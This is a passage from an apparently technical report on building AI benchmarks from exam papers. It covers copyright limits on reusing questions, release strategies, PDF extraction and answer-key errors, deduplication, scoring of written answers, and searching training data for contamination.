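*Refining the Standards for Korean-Style Fair Use*, a commentary on the decision, says this was the first time the Supreme Court had applied fair use in the 13 years since Korea adopted the doctrine. It concludes that fair use is now less likely where there was a reasonable opportunity to buy a licence, that public benefit is not decisive, and that the court was stricter than American courts.

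The ruling means that even an official exam paper that is free to download may contain works that nobody licensed for reuse. It does not decide what people who download the paper may do with it, or who owns KICE's own questions. A public dataset that reproduces a whole poem, with no time limit, would share the features that counted against KICE, although its builder could argue that testing software is further from the poem's purpose than helping students to revise. The risk is much smaller for a mathematics benchmark such as KCSAT-ML, because mathematics papers rarely reproduce literary works or art.

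### Four uses of an exam paper

Suppose a researcher downloads an exam paper that contains a recent poem and uses it to test a model on her own computer. She makes copies but gives none to anyone else, which is usually the easiest use to defend.

Testing a commercial model over the internet also puts a copy of the exam questions on the provider's servers. Sending them to one company probably doesn't count as sharing them with "the public", but the provider may keep the text, and the researcher's permission or exception may not cover the transfer. The UK research exception, for example, does not allow researchers to pass their copies to anyone else without the copyright owner's authorisation.

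Publishing the questions as a dataset makes the poem available to everyone, much as KICE did. A research exception that covers the researcher's own copying often will not cover publication. Copyright is also territorial, so a dataset that is lawful where its builders work may infringe in a country where people download it.

Finally, a developer who trains a model on the dataset makes further copies and needs a separate legal basis for them. The builders' open licence on the dataset does not cover the poem.

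### Exceptions in the EU, Japan and the United States

As of 2026, the EU and Japan have specific copyright exceptions for analysing works by computer, while the United States relies mainly on fair use, which courts decide case by case.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they have lawful access to in order to mine them for scientific research. They may keep the copies to verify their results, and contracts cannot remove the right. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. A ban like AQA's on a European exam website would not stop a university that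 met the conditions of Article 3, but it might stop a company.

It is less clear whether a ban in ordinary prose is machine-readable. The question arose when a German photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that had copied his picture while building a dataset of image links and descriptions. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 but suggested that ordinary language might be enough. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in 2025, and found that the wording had not been machine-readable when LAION made the copy in 2021.

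Running a benchmark may not count as text and data mining, because the researcher processes digital text automatically to learn about the model rather than the text. No court appears to have decided this. It also seems unsettled whether a researcher has "lawful access" to a poem that an exam body posted without permission. The directive's preamble says that lawful access includes content freely available online, but does not address content posted without permission.

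Both articles permit copying but not distribution to the public, so neither covers publishing a dataset. National research exceptions can go further. Germany allows a researcher to share up to 15% of a work, or all of a short work, with a limited group for non-commercial research, but this does not cover a dataset that anyone can download.

Article 4 is the main EU legal basis for commercial training, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting rights reservations. The article's text and data mining exception may not cover a model that memorises its training text. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, that this amounted to copying, and that the exception did not cover it. This was a first-instance decision, but the same reasoning could apply to a model that can reproduce a poem from an exam.

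Japan's exception is broader. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has permitted any necessary use of a work if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example and applies equally to commercial and academic users. Local testing, sending questions to a provider and training all fit the exception fairly well. Sharing a dataset may also qualify if it is only for machine analysis, but a website where people can read the poems or practise for the exam has another purpose.

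The Japanese exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database sold for data analysis. A publisher that sold past exam questions for testing AI could make a similar complaint about a free copy. Japanese courts do not appear to have ruled on such a case.

In the United States, where courts weigh much the same four factors as the Korean court did, district judges have reached different conclusions about whether training is fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence* (February 2025), a judge rejected fair use for a legal search company that had trained its system on questions and answers derived from a competitor's summaries of cases. Four months later, two California judges found that training language models on books was fair use. The judge in *Bartz v Anthropic* did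 not extend that finding to keeping a library of pirated books, and the judge in *Kadrey v Meta* stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market.

Both California judges refused to count lost fees for AI training as market harm, whereas the Korean court gave weight to a licensing market that did not yet exist but was likely to develop. American law may therefore be more favourable than Korean law to a developer that trains on lawfully obtained exam papers. These cases do not settle whether a researcher may test a model on copyrighted questions or publish them as a benchmark, and no American court appears to have decided either point. A researcher has a good fair use argument for testing, because the purpose is new and the public need not see the questions. Publishing a complete exam paper is harder to defend, especially if the exam body sells past papers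 to students.

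## How builders release a benchmark they may not be free to copy

Builders who are not allowed to republish a whole exam archive can leave out the restricted questions, publish instructions for rebuilding the benchmark from the official PDFs, do both, or write new questions on the same material. The more exam text they withhold, the harder it generally is to ensure that two researchers test their models on the same questions.

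### Leaving out restricted questions

An ordinary downloadable dataset is easiest for users because everyone gets the same file and has nothing to rebuild, but it can cover less. Son and colleagues released KMMLU this way. They removed exams with restrictive licences, and they also removed questions that quoted copyrighted Korean literature because dealing with each author separately was impractical. A high KMMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret a modern Korean poem.

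The builders checked the 35,030 test questions by hand, along with 225 validation questions that serve as examples in prompts. They replaced 147 test questions, at least some of them because of copyrighted material. The 208,522 training questions were too many to check by hand, so they removed those that came from sources the manual review had identified as private, or from web pages with copyright information in the header or footer.

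This filter probably missed some protected material. Copyright does not depend on a notice, and users of question-sharing websites can upload a poem without naming the poet. At the test set's replacement rate, about 875 of the training set's questions would need replacing, although the filter presumably caught some of them.

KMMLU has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-ND) that lets anyone share the dataset with credit but not distribute an altered version. This helps keep a single version in circulation, which makes scores easier to compare. But anyone who translated the benchmark, or fixed the faulty questions that Hong and colleagues later found, would need the builders' permission to publish the result. The builders, Son and colleagues, released a draft for six months before settling on the final version. They received five reports of problems and changed 741 questions.

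### Why a licence label may not protect users

An open licence on a dataset covers only what its builders own, so if they included a copyrighted poem by mistake, the poet could object to users' copies as well as the builders'. In most countries, a user who honestly relied on the licence would still infringe copyright, though a court might award lower damages. The current Creative Commons licences also disclaim any guarantee that the licensor owns the material.

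A dispute over MATH, a widely used set of 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions, shows that a licence label does not guarantee that a benchmark is free to copy. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the dataset, *competition math*, linked to a licence in the builders' repository. On 2 January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches competition mathematics, complained to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, alleging that the problems came from its online learning platform, Alcumus. The company had compared the two collections with a script and found that more than 10,000 of the problems closely matched its own.

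Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset. Its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, cites a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law. The act generally shields a host from liability for users' uploads if it removes the material promptly after a valid complaint, so hosts have a strong reason to act before a court decides who is right. Ownership was probably complicated here, because the dataset's description traces the problems to competitions such as the AMC and AIME, which the Mathematical Association of America runs. Art of Problem Solving may therefore not own all the questions it matched.

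The removal also affected software that loaded the dataset from its old address. Chenxi622 (2025) started a discussion on GitHub about one such testing tool. On 10 January, a contributor suggested switching to another copy of MATH and selecting the hardest problems, which were the only ones the test used. This would get the test running again, but the other copy contained the same problems and was open to the same complaint.

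### Publishing instructions instead of questions

A rebuild recipe consists of code and annotations that let users reconstruct a benchmark from the official PDFs, so the builders do not redistribute any exam text. Park and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards*, released KoNET this way. The benchmark has 2,377 questions from the CSAT and Korea's school-equivalency exams. They could not find detailed licence terms from KICE, only an indication that it allowed non-commercial use. They therefore released code that converts the PDFs once users have downloaded them, and even the sample questions in their paper are imitations.

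Park and colleagues released KCSAT-ML, their mathematics benchmark, as scripts and a set of bounding boxes, which are the coordinates of the rectangle each question occupies on a PDF page. The user downloads the exam booklet from KICE, and the scripts crop each question, save it as an image and attach details such as the year, paper, question number and, where available, the candidates' error rate.

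The builders avoid distributing the exam, but their users copy it when they download the booklet, crop the questions and send the images to a model. Each user therefore needs permission or a copyright exception. KICE's indication about non-commercial use may be enough for a university, but probably not for a company testing a product. It also cannot cover any poems and articles in KoNET's Korean-language exam papers whose copyright belongs to others.

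A recipe also depends on files that its builders do not control. If the exam body moves a PDF, the download fails and the user notices. If it revises the PDF, the errors can be harder to spot. When a new edition has different margins or an extra page, the old coordinates may cut a question in half, and the model will lose marks for information it never received. Exam bodies may also respond to rulings like the Korean one by blanking out poems in old papers, so the script would crop the right part of the page but the passage would be missing.

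Some benchmarks are even harder to rebuild. In *EduArt*, Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) tested models on 871 art history questions but released only their processing code, because the questions are under copyright. They took 203 questions from published Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college-level courses. The other 668 came from an Italian publisher's exercise website, which requires a login.

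Spinaci and colleagues collected the Italian questions with a script that submitted an answer to each one and took a screenshot of the marked result. Two AI models then transcribed the screenshots, and the researchers reviewed any differences between the transcriptions. They have made this method repeatable, but anyone repeating it would need an account, and the publisher would have to keep the same exercises online. The new transcription might also contain different mistakes, so other researchers may end up with a slightly different benchmark.

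### Combining hosted questions with a recipe

Sugiura and colleagues checked the licences for JFinBench exam by exam and decided separately on the questions and the answers. Some of the answers come from TAC, a Japanese cram school. The builders host whatever they consider free to share and provide instructions for recreating the rest.

| Exam (number of items) | Rights in the questions | Source of and rights in the answers | What users receive |
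|---|---|---|---|
| Certified public accountant, short-answer stage (93) | Public Data License | Official, under the same licence | Questions and answers |
| Certified tax accountant (40) | Public Data License | TAC, all rights reserved | Questions, and a recipe for the answers |
| Financial planning, Level 1 (65) | Reusable with credit and a notice of changes | Official, but the terms may not cover written model answers | Questions, 50 answers given as option numbers, and a recipe for the other 15 |
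| Bank counter services, Level 1 (66) | Reusable with credit and a notice of changes | Official; the hosted answers are option symbols and figures | Questions and answers |
| Nissho bookkeeping, Level 1 (24) | All rights reserved | TAC, all rights reserved | Recipe only |
| Zensho bookkeeping, Level 1 (33) | Permission required beyond educational use | Official, with the same restriction | Recipe only |

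Builders need to decide separately whether they can release an exam's questions and its answers. For the tax accountant exam, the government publishes the questions under an open licence, but the answers come from TAC's bulletins, which the builders may not redistribute. The answer field for these questions is therefore null (empty) in the hosted dataset. A scoring program that does not check for null fields might skip the questions or mark every response wrong.

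Of the 321 items, 209 are ready to use and 55 have a question but no answer. Users must rebuild the other 57 completely.

The recipes copy specified stretches of text from each PDF's text layer, the machine-readable characters stored in the file, and add the builders' own formatting. The program then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the text, and compares it with the one the builders published. Changing even one character almost always changes the hash, so a match confirms that the user has the builders' exact text. This largely prevents unnoticed differences between local copies.

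A hash mismatch does not show how serious the difference is. The exam body may have corrected an important number, or the user's PDF software may have added a space. If the official file has changed, the builders will need to publish a new recipe and hash, and scores on the old and new wording may not be comparable. A hash also cannot restore a missing file, and TAC has no obvious obligation to keep its bulletins online.

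Sugiura and colleagues state that a recipe does not give users permission to use the source material. For example, a company that wants to rebuild the Zensho questions needs the exam body's consent or a copyright exception that covers its use.

Some users will probably skip the recipes and test only the hosted items, which can change both the scores and the ranking. In the published results, Qwen3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro practically tie across the six exams, at 62.5% and 62.1%. On the public accountant, financial planning and counter services exams alone, MiMo-V2.6-Pro leads by 63.3% to 59.7%. (These averages include the 15 financial planning questions whose answers require the recipe.)

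The same change would raise Claude Fable 5 from 95.8% to 99.0%, because it leaves out the tax accountant exam, where the model scored 79.4%. The two leading models scored at least 96% on every other exam, so users who skip the recipes lose the most useful exam for comparing the strongest models. They should list the exams they included when they report a score.

### Writing new questions on the same material

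Copyright protects wording, not ideas, so a builder can study protected material and write new questions about it. Ermilov (2026) did this for *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, using two textbooks and a set of open university course materials. Software converted the sources to text and divided them into chapters. GPT-5.2 then read each chapter and wrote 5 to 12 questions about its concepts, under instructions not to copy sentences or descriptive phrases. Ermilov, a specialist in the field, reviewed the results.

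Users receive all 505 questions with their answers, explanations and references to the source chapters. They do not have to find any PDFs, and they do not need the textbook publishers' permission if the questions take only ideas from the books. However, the builder copied whole chapters to process them, and that copying needs its own licence or copyright exception.

A question that follows the original too closely could infringe even if every sentence is reworded, for example if a medical question keeps the same patient history, test results and answer options. Ermilov therefore also ruled out close paraphrases of distinctive problems. The review included a check for copied phrases in only two to five questions per chapter, so a close paraphrase could have gone unnoticed.

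The new questions also had faults that let a model guess the answer without knowing the subject. In the first version, the correct option was the longest of the four in more than 55% of questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The word "always" appeared in 49 wrong options and no correct ones. After Ermilov lengthened some wrong options and reworded others, the correct option was still the longest in 43.2% of questions, so a model could score at least that much by always choosing the longest option.

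Ermilov argues that these patterns should not affect comparisons between models, because every model answers the same questions. This holds only if the patterns help every model equally. The test also left little room to compare the strongest models, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview answering 504 of the 505 questions correctly.

A builder could use the same method on past exam papers, but the new questions would have no official answers, so experts would have to check them. The original candidates' results and the pass mark would no longer apply either, because the new questions might be easier or harder. A high score would suggest that a model knows the syllabus material, but not that it would pass the exam.

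## Turning exam PDFs into test items

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but usually not which characters make up a question, an option or an answer. Benchmark builders have to recover this structure using software, manual work or both. Mistakes at this stage change scores for reasons unrelated to the models. For example, if a program attaches the wrong answer to a question, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong.

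### From 13,812 papers to 253,674 questions

Huang and colleagues published counts for each step of their work on OpenTWBench's exam questions. Their program processed 13,812 exam papers and accepted 11,621. It rejected 2,002 because it could not recover all the questions and 188 because it found none, and one download failed. One unreadable question can therefore exclude a whole paper. Builders with such a large archive can accept these losses, but papers with complicated layouts are probably underrepresented.

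The program extracted 629,343 questions from the accepted papers, but fewer than half reached the benchmark:

| Step | Questions |
|---|---|
| **Extracted from the accepted papers** | **629,343** |
| Reprints of earlier questions | −265,736 |
| Questions in English | −70,386 |
| Not exactly four options | −14,779 |
| Dependent on a missing figure (first search) | −6,113 |
| Voided by the ministry | −5,430 |
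| More than one correct option | −3,513 |
| Already in TMMLU+ | −2,948 |
| Continuing an earlier question | −2,876 |
| Correct option far longer than the others | −1,198 |
| Other faults | −510 |
| **Published** | **255,854** |
| Dependent on missing material (second search) | −2,180 |
| **Scored** | **253,674** |

After reprints, the largest group to filter out was questions in English. Two early versions of the filter deleted 18,634 valid medical questions because their answer options contained English terms. The final version checks only the stem, which is the question without its options.

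The published dataset still includes the 2,180 questions from the second search, along with a list of which ones to ignore. Anyone who overlooks the list will test models on a slightly different set of questions.

Even the cleaned set is too large to run on every model, so the public leaderboard uses a sample of up to 150 questions per subject, 22,021 in total. This gives small subjects much more weight than they have in the full set. Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.2% on the full set, which includes many questions on medicine, a subject the model does well in. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would score 80.1% with the sample's mix of subjects.

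*KMMMU* also removes easy questions. It started with 68,214 and dropped every one that any of four models answered correctly, which left 3,466. This makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but the scores no longer measure how well a model would do on the original exams. The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays in. If 0.5% of the original questions had wrong keys and all of those survived, they would make up about a tenth of the final set.

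### Errors that produce normal-looking questions

Some extraction errors are obvious because the program crashes or the text is gibberish. Others produce questions that look normal, and Huang and colleagues describe several that would have damaged OpenTWBench.

The first problem was the circled letters that mark the options. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, reserves a private range for characters that organisations define themselves. The ministry's PDFs use five of these for the option letters. Ordinary software does not recognise them and so cannot tell where each option begins, so the builders had to translate each one into its letter. They also had to avoid NFKC, a common clean-up method that replaces special characters with plainer ones, because it would make changes such as turning m² into m2.

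The answer keys caused a more serious problem. They are laid out as grids, and software often reads the cells in the wrong order or joins the first answer in a row to the row's label. If the first three answers are B, D and A and the program skips the first cell, question 1 gets D, question 2 gets A, and so on through the paper. A model that answered everything correctly would score about 25%, because neighbouring answers match only by chance. The proportions of A, B, C and D would hardly change, so summary statistics would look normal.

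Huang and colleagues caught this error by checking individual questions against their knowledge of the subject. Their program now matches answers to questions by position on the page. Reprinted questions provide another check, because shifted answers would usually differ from those in other printings of the same question. This check fails if the ministry reprinted the whole paper and the program shifted the answers in both copies the same way.

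A program that splits an exam into questions can mistake a number inside a question for the start of a new one. If a law question cites Article 15 of a statute, for example, the program may read "15" as the start of question 15 and cut the law question in two. The builders therefore require question numbers to run in increasing order, and they reject any exam paper whose stated number of questions differs from the number the program found.

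Missing figures were the hardest problem to detect. The first search looked for phrases such as "the figure below" instead of just 圖, the Chinese character for "figure", because 圖 is also the first character of a word for "books" and searching for it would have deleted questions about library classification. The phrase search missed a question about a muscle marked with an asterisk, and questions that described an ultrasound image in words and then asked what it showed.

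The builders noticed the problem when they looked into subjects with unusually low scores. They then reviewed all 148 subjects and found faulty questions in 97. About 86% of the faulty questions depended on a figure, 7% continued an earlier question, and the rest needed a missing table, passage or attachment. Huang and colleagues point out that wrongly deleted questions are easy to find, because the builder can read through the deletions. Faulty questions that remain are mixed in with the good ones, so finding them means checking the whole set again.

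### Finding repeated questions

To find reprints and check their answers, Huang and colleagues used a method with four steps:

1. Make a fingerprint of each question from its stem and its options, with the options sorted so that their original order does not matter.
2. Group the questions that have the same fingerprint.
3. Look up the text of the option that each official answer letter refers to.
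4. Compare these texts within each group, and flag the group if they differ.

The third step is necessary because exam bodies often change the order of the options. For example, an exam might ask "A lack of which vitamin causes scurvy?" in two years, with the options in a different order each time.

| | 2019 paper | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| A | Vitamin A | Vitamin K |
| B | Vitamin C | Vitamin D |
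| C | Vitamin D | Vitamin C |
| D | Vitamin K | Vitamin A |
| Official answer | B | C |

Both keys give vitamin C, but under different letters, so a program that compared only the letters would report a conflict. Comparing letters can also hide a real conflict. If the 2022 key had mistakenly listed B, the letters would match even though one key gave vitamin C and the other vitamin D.

When Huang and colleagues checked TMMLU+, the older Taiwanese benchmark, they mistakenly compared answer letters and found 322 conflicts. When they compared the answer text instead, only one conflict remained, a chemistry question with the answer 5 in one place and 7 in another.

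This method produced the 99.91% agreement over 31,312 groups mentioned earlier. Of the 27 flagged groups, only two were real conflicts, one about how to load cargo on a ship and the other about the signal from a magnetic sensor. Fourteen of the false alarms involved questions with the same wording but different figures, such as two heart traces with different diagnoses. Another nine differed only in spacing or punctuation, one had revised options, and one referred to a patient described elsewhere in the exam paper.

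The fingerprint has to include the options because examiners reuse stems for different questions. The stem "Which ventilation mode does the figure below show?" appeared six times in Taiwan's exams between 2014 and 2019, with new options each time and three different answers. In the leaderboard sample, 247 separate questions share 119 stems, so a program that matched stems alone would discard 128 of those questions.

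An exact fingerprint misses questions that examiners have reworded. KMMMU instead removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing the similarity of text and images. This finds more repeats but may also remove distinct questions. For example, two tax calculations can share almost every word but have different answers because one number has changed.

### Leakage between a benchmark's own splits

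Many benchmarks are divided into parts called splits. Developers can train a model on one split, adjust it with another, and keep the test split for the final score. A benchmark may also have a small set of worked examples to include in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. If the same question appears in the test split and one of the others, the model may be given the answer before the test.

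Huang and colleagues found that 136 of the 20,160 test questions in TMMLU+ also appeared in another split, including 22 in the training split. These questions make up about 0.7% of the test, so the overlap could raise a score by at most 0.7 percentage points. That could still matter when two models are nearly tied and only one developer used the other splits. The KMMLU overlap described earlier was larger, at about 5.5%.

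Builders can keep exact repeats from appearing in more than one split by grouping duplicates before they divide the benchmark, then putting each group into a single split. Dividing the questions at random first will scatter reprints across the splits.

### Checking every question by hand

JFinBench draws on six Japanese financial exams with very different layouts, including bookkeeping forms and tables that ordinary text extraction scrambles. Sugiura and colleagues therefore converted the exam papers in three stages. The benchmark has only 321 items, so they could check all of them.

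First, a program turned each page into an image, and Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed it, keeping the tables and marking the place of any figure. To catch missing or invented text, the program compared the transcription's character counts with those of the PDF's own text. This check would catch a missing digit but not two swapped digits, because swapping them doesn't change the counts.

Claude Code, a programming agent, then wrote separate code for each exam to divide the transcription into questions and attach the options, answers and figures. It also built a page that showed each finished item beside the original. One researcher compared every item with its source and described any problems to the agent in ordinary language. The agent corrected its code or the item, and the researcher checked the result.

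The agent's code made mistakes at this stage, such as treating a list of conditions as the answer options and leaving "continued on next page" in the middle of a question. Some questions were missing their figures, and some diagrams were cut off at the edge.

The human check took about 12 hours, or just over two minutes per item. At that rate, one person would need about 9,600 hours, more than four years of full-time work, to check OpenTWBench's published questions. Large benchmarks therefore have to rely on automatic rules and sampling. Checking every item can make a small benchmark much cleaner, though JFinBench had only one reviewer per item and does not report how many errors reviewers missed. Small sets also suit testing soon after an exam. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), for example, used 46 questions.

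### Stating which law applies

Even a perfectly transcribed question may have a different answer today, because laws and accounting standards change. Every JFinBench prompt therefore includes the exam date and the date of the applicable law, for example 1 April 2026.

Even when a test item states the date that determines which law applies, the model still has to know or find that law. In one question from the public accountant exam, two statements depended on rules that changed in March 2026. Claude Fable 5, whose reported knowledge cutoff is January 2026, failed the question in all three attempts because it applied the old rules. With web search, it found the rules in force on the stated date and answered correctly every time.

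Old exam papers can cause the opposite problem, because a model that applies the current law may lose a mark when the official answer is out of date. The general instructions Huang and colleagues gave models on OpenTWBench include no date, although the questions span fifteen years. None of the 27 flagged groups involved a change in the law. But examiners may stop reusing a question when the law changes, in which case comparing reprints would not reveal outdated answers.

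### Images or transcribed text

Some benchmark builders avoid transcription errors by giving models a picture of each question. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 8,000 civil-service questions from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the EU. Annotators cropped each question from the page by hand. The researchers avoided optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from images, because it can misread characters and lose tables or formulas.

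*mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) takes its 1,460 questions from 24 papers of India's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the country's leading technical institutes. Automatic tools gave inadequate results, so annotators drew a box around every question. Models receive all the questions as images, although only about 30% need a figure.

An image-only test measures reading as well as knowledge of the subject. Kim and colleagues found that some models scored over 90% on questions from Taiwan and the EU but under 30% on Japanese ones. They suggest that the models had trouble reading Japanese pages. But the questions differ by region, so the Japanese ones may also have been harder or required more local knowledge.

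Giving a model the same questions in different forms is a better way to isolate the effect of reading. Park and Kim did this with KoNET, their benchmark of Korean school exams. The models received the text from an OCR program, the image, or both, and scored as follows:

| Model | OCR text only | Image only | Image and OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.4% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.9% | 83.4% |
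| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% | 73.5% | 80.6% |
| HyperCLOVA X | 70.9% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 25.5 points when given each question's text as well as its image, so it had evidently failed to read many questions it could otherwise answer. HyperCLOVA X, from a Korean company, gained nothing. It beat Gemini by 27 points on images alone, but the two scored almost the same when given both. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably read Korean better.

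Transcription can lose formatting as well as figures. Korean language exams often ask about an underlined phrase or the text in a box, and these questions make no sense without the formatting. *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (2025) describes a benchmark of such exams. Its builders added tags for underlining, bold type and boxes, and also had to deal with frequent OCR errors, such as typos and broken characters.

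In *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*, annotators replaced figures with written descriptions when they could express the same meaning in words. This works well for a simple table or circuit, but a description of an X-ray may give away part of the diagnosis the candidate is meant to make, as "a fracture of the left wrist" does.

Takami and colleagues released their questions from Japan's national school assessment as both images and text. The original pages contain speech bubbles, instrument readings and vertical writing, so the researchers put the text into reading order by hand and marked where each figure belonged. They then used both forms to test how much the figures mattered. On multiple-choice science questions, nine models averaged 64.6% with the images and 53.5% without them, so a model can answer many questions from the text alone, even when the page includes a picture. On Japanese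 language questions, the models did slightly worse with the images, by two answers out of 45.

Researchers studying contamination also need the text to search a training corpus for matching passages. A builder who keeps only images will have to transcribe them first.

### Scoring written answers and partial credit

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score, since a program only has to compare the model's choice with the answer key. They make up 193 of JFinBench's 321 items. Sugiura and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to judge the answers to the rest.

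The judge marks each of the 87 short answers right or wrong, but accepts different ways of writing the same answer, such as "18 months" for "1 year and 6 months". If a question has several blanks, all of them must be correct.

The 18 long forms receive partial credit for each correct blank. A model that fills in 30 of 40 blanks correctly scores 75%, while an all-or-nothing rule would give it zero. Many blanks depend on each other, so one early mistake can make several later figures wrong. A human examiner might give marks for the correct method, but the judge only compares each figure with the key.

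For the 23 essays, the judge lists the key points in the official or cram-school answer and counts how many the model covered. A response that covers four of five points scores 80%. The judge does not deduct marks for a false statement unless it contradicts a key point, so a long answer with some errors may score higher than it would in the real exam. The judge also makes a new list each time, so it may grade two responses to the same question by slightly different standards.

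Sugiura and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. No model's overall score changed by more than 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same. This suggests the choice of judge made little difference, but both judges could share a bias that a human examiner would not have.

KMMMU compared its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human graders on 600 responses. The judge agreed with the graders 88–98% of the time, depending on which model wrote the responses, and the graders agreed with each other 91–99% of the time. But most KMMMU questions are multiple-choice, which makes the responses fairly simple to judge.

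Explanations are harder to judge. On ten open-ended mathematics questions from the Japanese school assessment, two of Takami's team marked 85% of GPT-5's answers correct, against 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When GPT-4o was the judge, GPT-5 got 60% and Gemini got 80%. The team also tried a simpler measure, counting the characters an answer shares with the official one. In science, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on this measure (0.52 against 0.32), although the human markers had accepted 45% of Claude's answers and 70% of Gemini's. A correct explanation in different words can share few characters with the official answer. These results are rough, with only ten questions per subject, but they are a good reason to have people mark at least a sample of written answers.

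Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers. On the 2025 JEE Advanced, random guessing would earn −46 marks out of 360, so Mukherjee and Ghosh also let models skip questions on which the models' answers varied too much over ten attempts. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 254 to 285. Human candidates can also skip questions, but they get only one attempt at the paper.

Numerical answers need care because the official key may accept a range of values. Mukherjee and Ghosh could not find official keys for every paper, so they collected answers from five coaching institutes and generally used the majority answer. Only 30 of 1,476 questions lacked a clear majority. Most of those 30 were numerical, and the institutes had given a single value or a narrower range than the official key.

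### Finding the answer in the response

A program has to find the multiple-choice answer in a model's response before it can score that answer. Huang and colleagues tested one model on the same civics questions with two methods, and it scored 20.8% with one and 93.9% with the other.

The first method sent the question without any format instructions, then used a program to search the response for an option letter. The model often kept writing after it had answered, and the program picked up letters from the later text. It once extracted a "W", which was not an option. The second method told the model to put its final letter inside a \boxed{} command, and counted the answer as wrong if the program could not find a letter there. The 73-point difference therefore reflects changes to both the instructions and the search.

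A small flaw in the instructions can also change how models rank. An early version used 甲, a traditional Chinese label for the first item in a list, to show where the answer letter should go. Mistral-Large-675B copied it, answering with 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁 instead of A, B, C and D. It came last with 58.2%, but rose to first with 83.9% when the instructions were clearer. Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 of 60,389 answers to the same flaw.

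More lenient scoring does not necessarily solve the problem. Until October 2026, OpenTWBench's leaderboard searched the whole response whenever a model had not used the box, so it scored models that ignored the instructions more generously than those that followed them. When Huang and colleagues corrected this, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points. The leaderboard now ranks models by the strict score and shows the lenient one beside it.

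Both scores can be useful. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model adapted for Taiwan, scored 16.5% on the exam questions under the strict rule, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Only 32.2% of its responses used the box, so about half of its boxed answers were correct. Its lenient score was 47.9%, which is probably a better measure of its ability to answer the questions.

EuraGovExam also counts answers in the wrong format as incorrect, which probably explains some of its lowest scores. Random guessing would score 23.7%, but LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B scored 7.2%. A model that guessed every answer but used the right format only 30% of the time would score about the same.

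Missing answers also affect how to interpret Qwen3.8-27B's low law scores of 43–50% on OpenTWBench. Only 64–75% of its responses in these subjects contained a readable answer. The rest often reached the length limit while the model was still working through the options. If 70% of its responses were readable and it scored 47%, about two-thirds of its readable answers would have been correct. A longer limit may not help much. When Huang and colleagues doubled it for one law subject, the model gained readable answers to 130 questions but lost them for 103 others, and its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

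## Searching training data for exam questions

A developer who still has the training corpus can search it for the text of a benchmark. Any overlap means that the model could have learned a question during training, but does not prove that it remembered the question or gained marks from it.

### How exam questions reach a corpus

Exam questions can enter training data most directly from the exam body's own PDF, if the developer converts PDFs to text. Other people also soon copy the questions. Cram schools post them with worked answers, candidates discuss them on forums, and publishers reprint them in practice books, parts of which may also end up online. These copies often put the answer next to the question. Some benchmark builders consider PDF-only sources safer because many corpora consist mainly of ordinary web pages, but the copies can bring the same questions into those corpora.

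*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian model, reports a search of the model's training data for about 15,000 benchmark questions. The developers found overlap for 73 of them (0.49%) and read all 73 cases. In 23, the source was a prep-school website that had republished past papers from the national high-school exam (ENEM), the bar exam (OAB) or university entrance exams. Exam material can get into training data without developers choosing it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model, notes that a Tamil web crawl already contains such material.

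Publishing a benchmark gives its questions more ways into training data. The questions usually sit in a public repository, and other people copy them into new benchmarks, online quizzes, blog posts and research papers. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces examples of overlap to such copies.

Developers can also introduce exam questions when they prepare data for fine-tuning, the later training on worked examples. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, warns of synthetic data built from benchmark problems and of public datasets that include test questions. The highest rate of matching documents in its data (0.026%) was in the reasoning examples for fine-tuning, not in the web text. The Brazilian team found a bar-exam question whose entire story, including the fictitious names, appeared almost word for word in a synthetic instruction, which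 a search of web pages alone would have missed.

### An n-gram search, step by step

Most searches look for matching n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A typical search has six steps:

1. Normalise the benchmark and the corpus, for example by converting both to lower case and removing punctuation.
2. Cut each question into overlapping n-grams. If *n* is 8, the first runs from word 1 to word 8, the second from word 2 to word 9, and so on.
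3. Look up every n-gram in the corpus.
4. Calculate the share of the question's words that fall inside a matching n-gram, and flag the question if this share reaches a threshold.
5. Split the benchmark into matched and clean questions.
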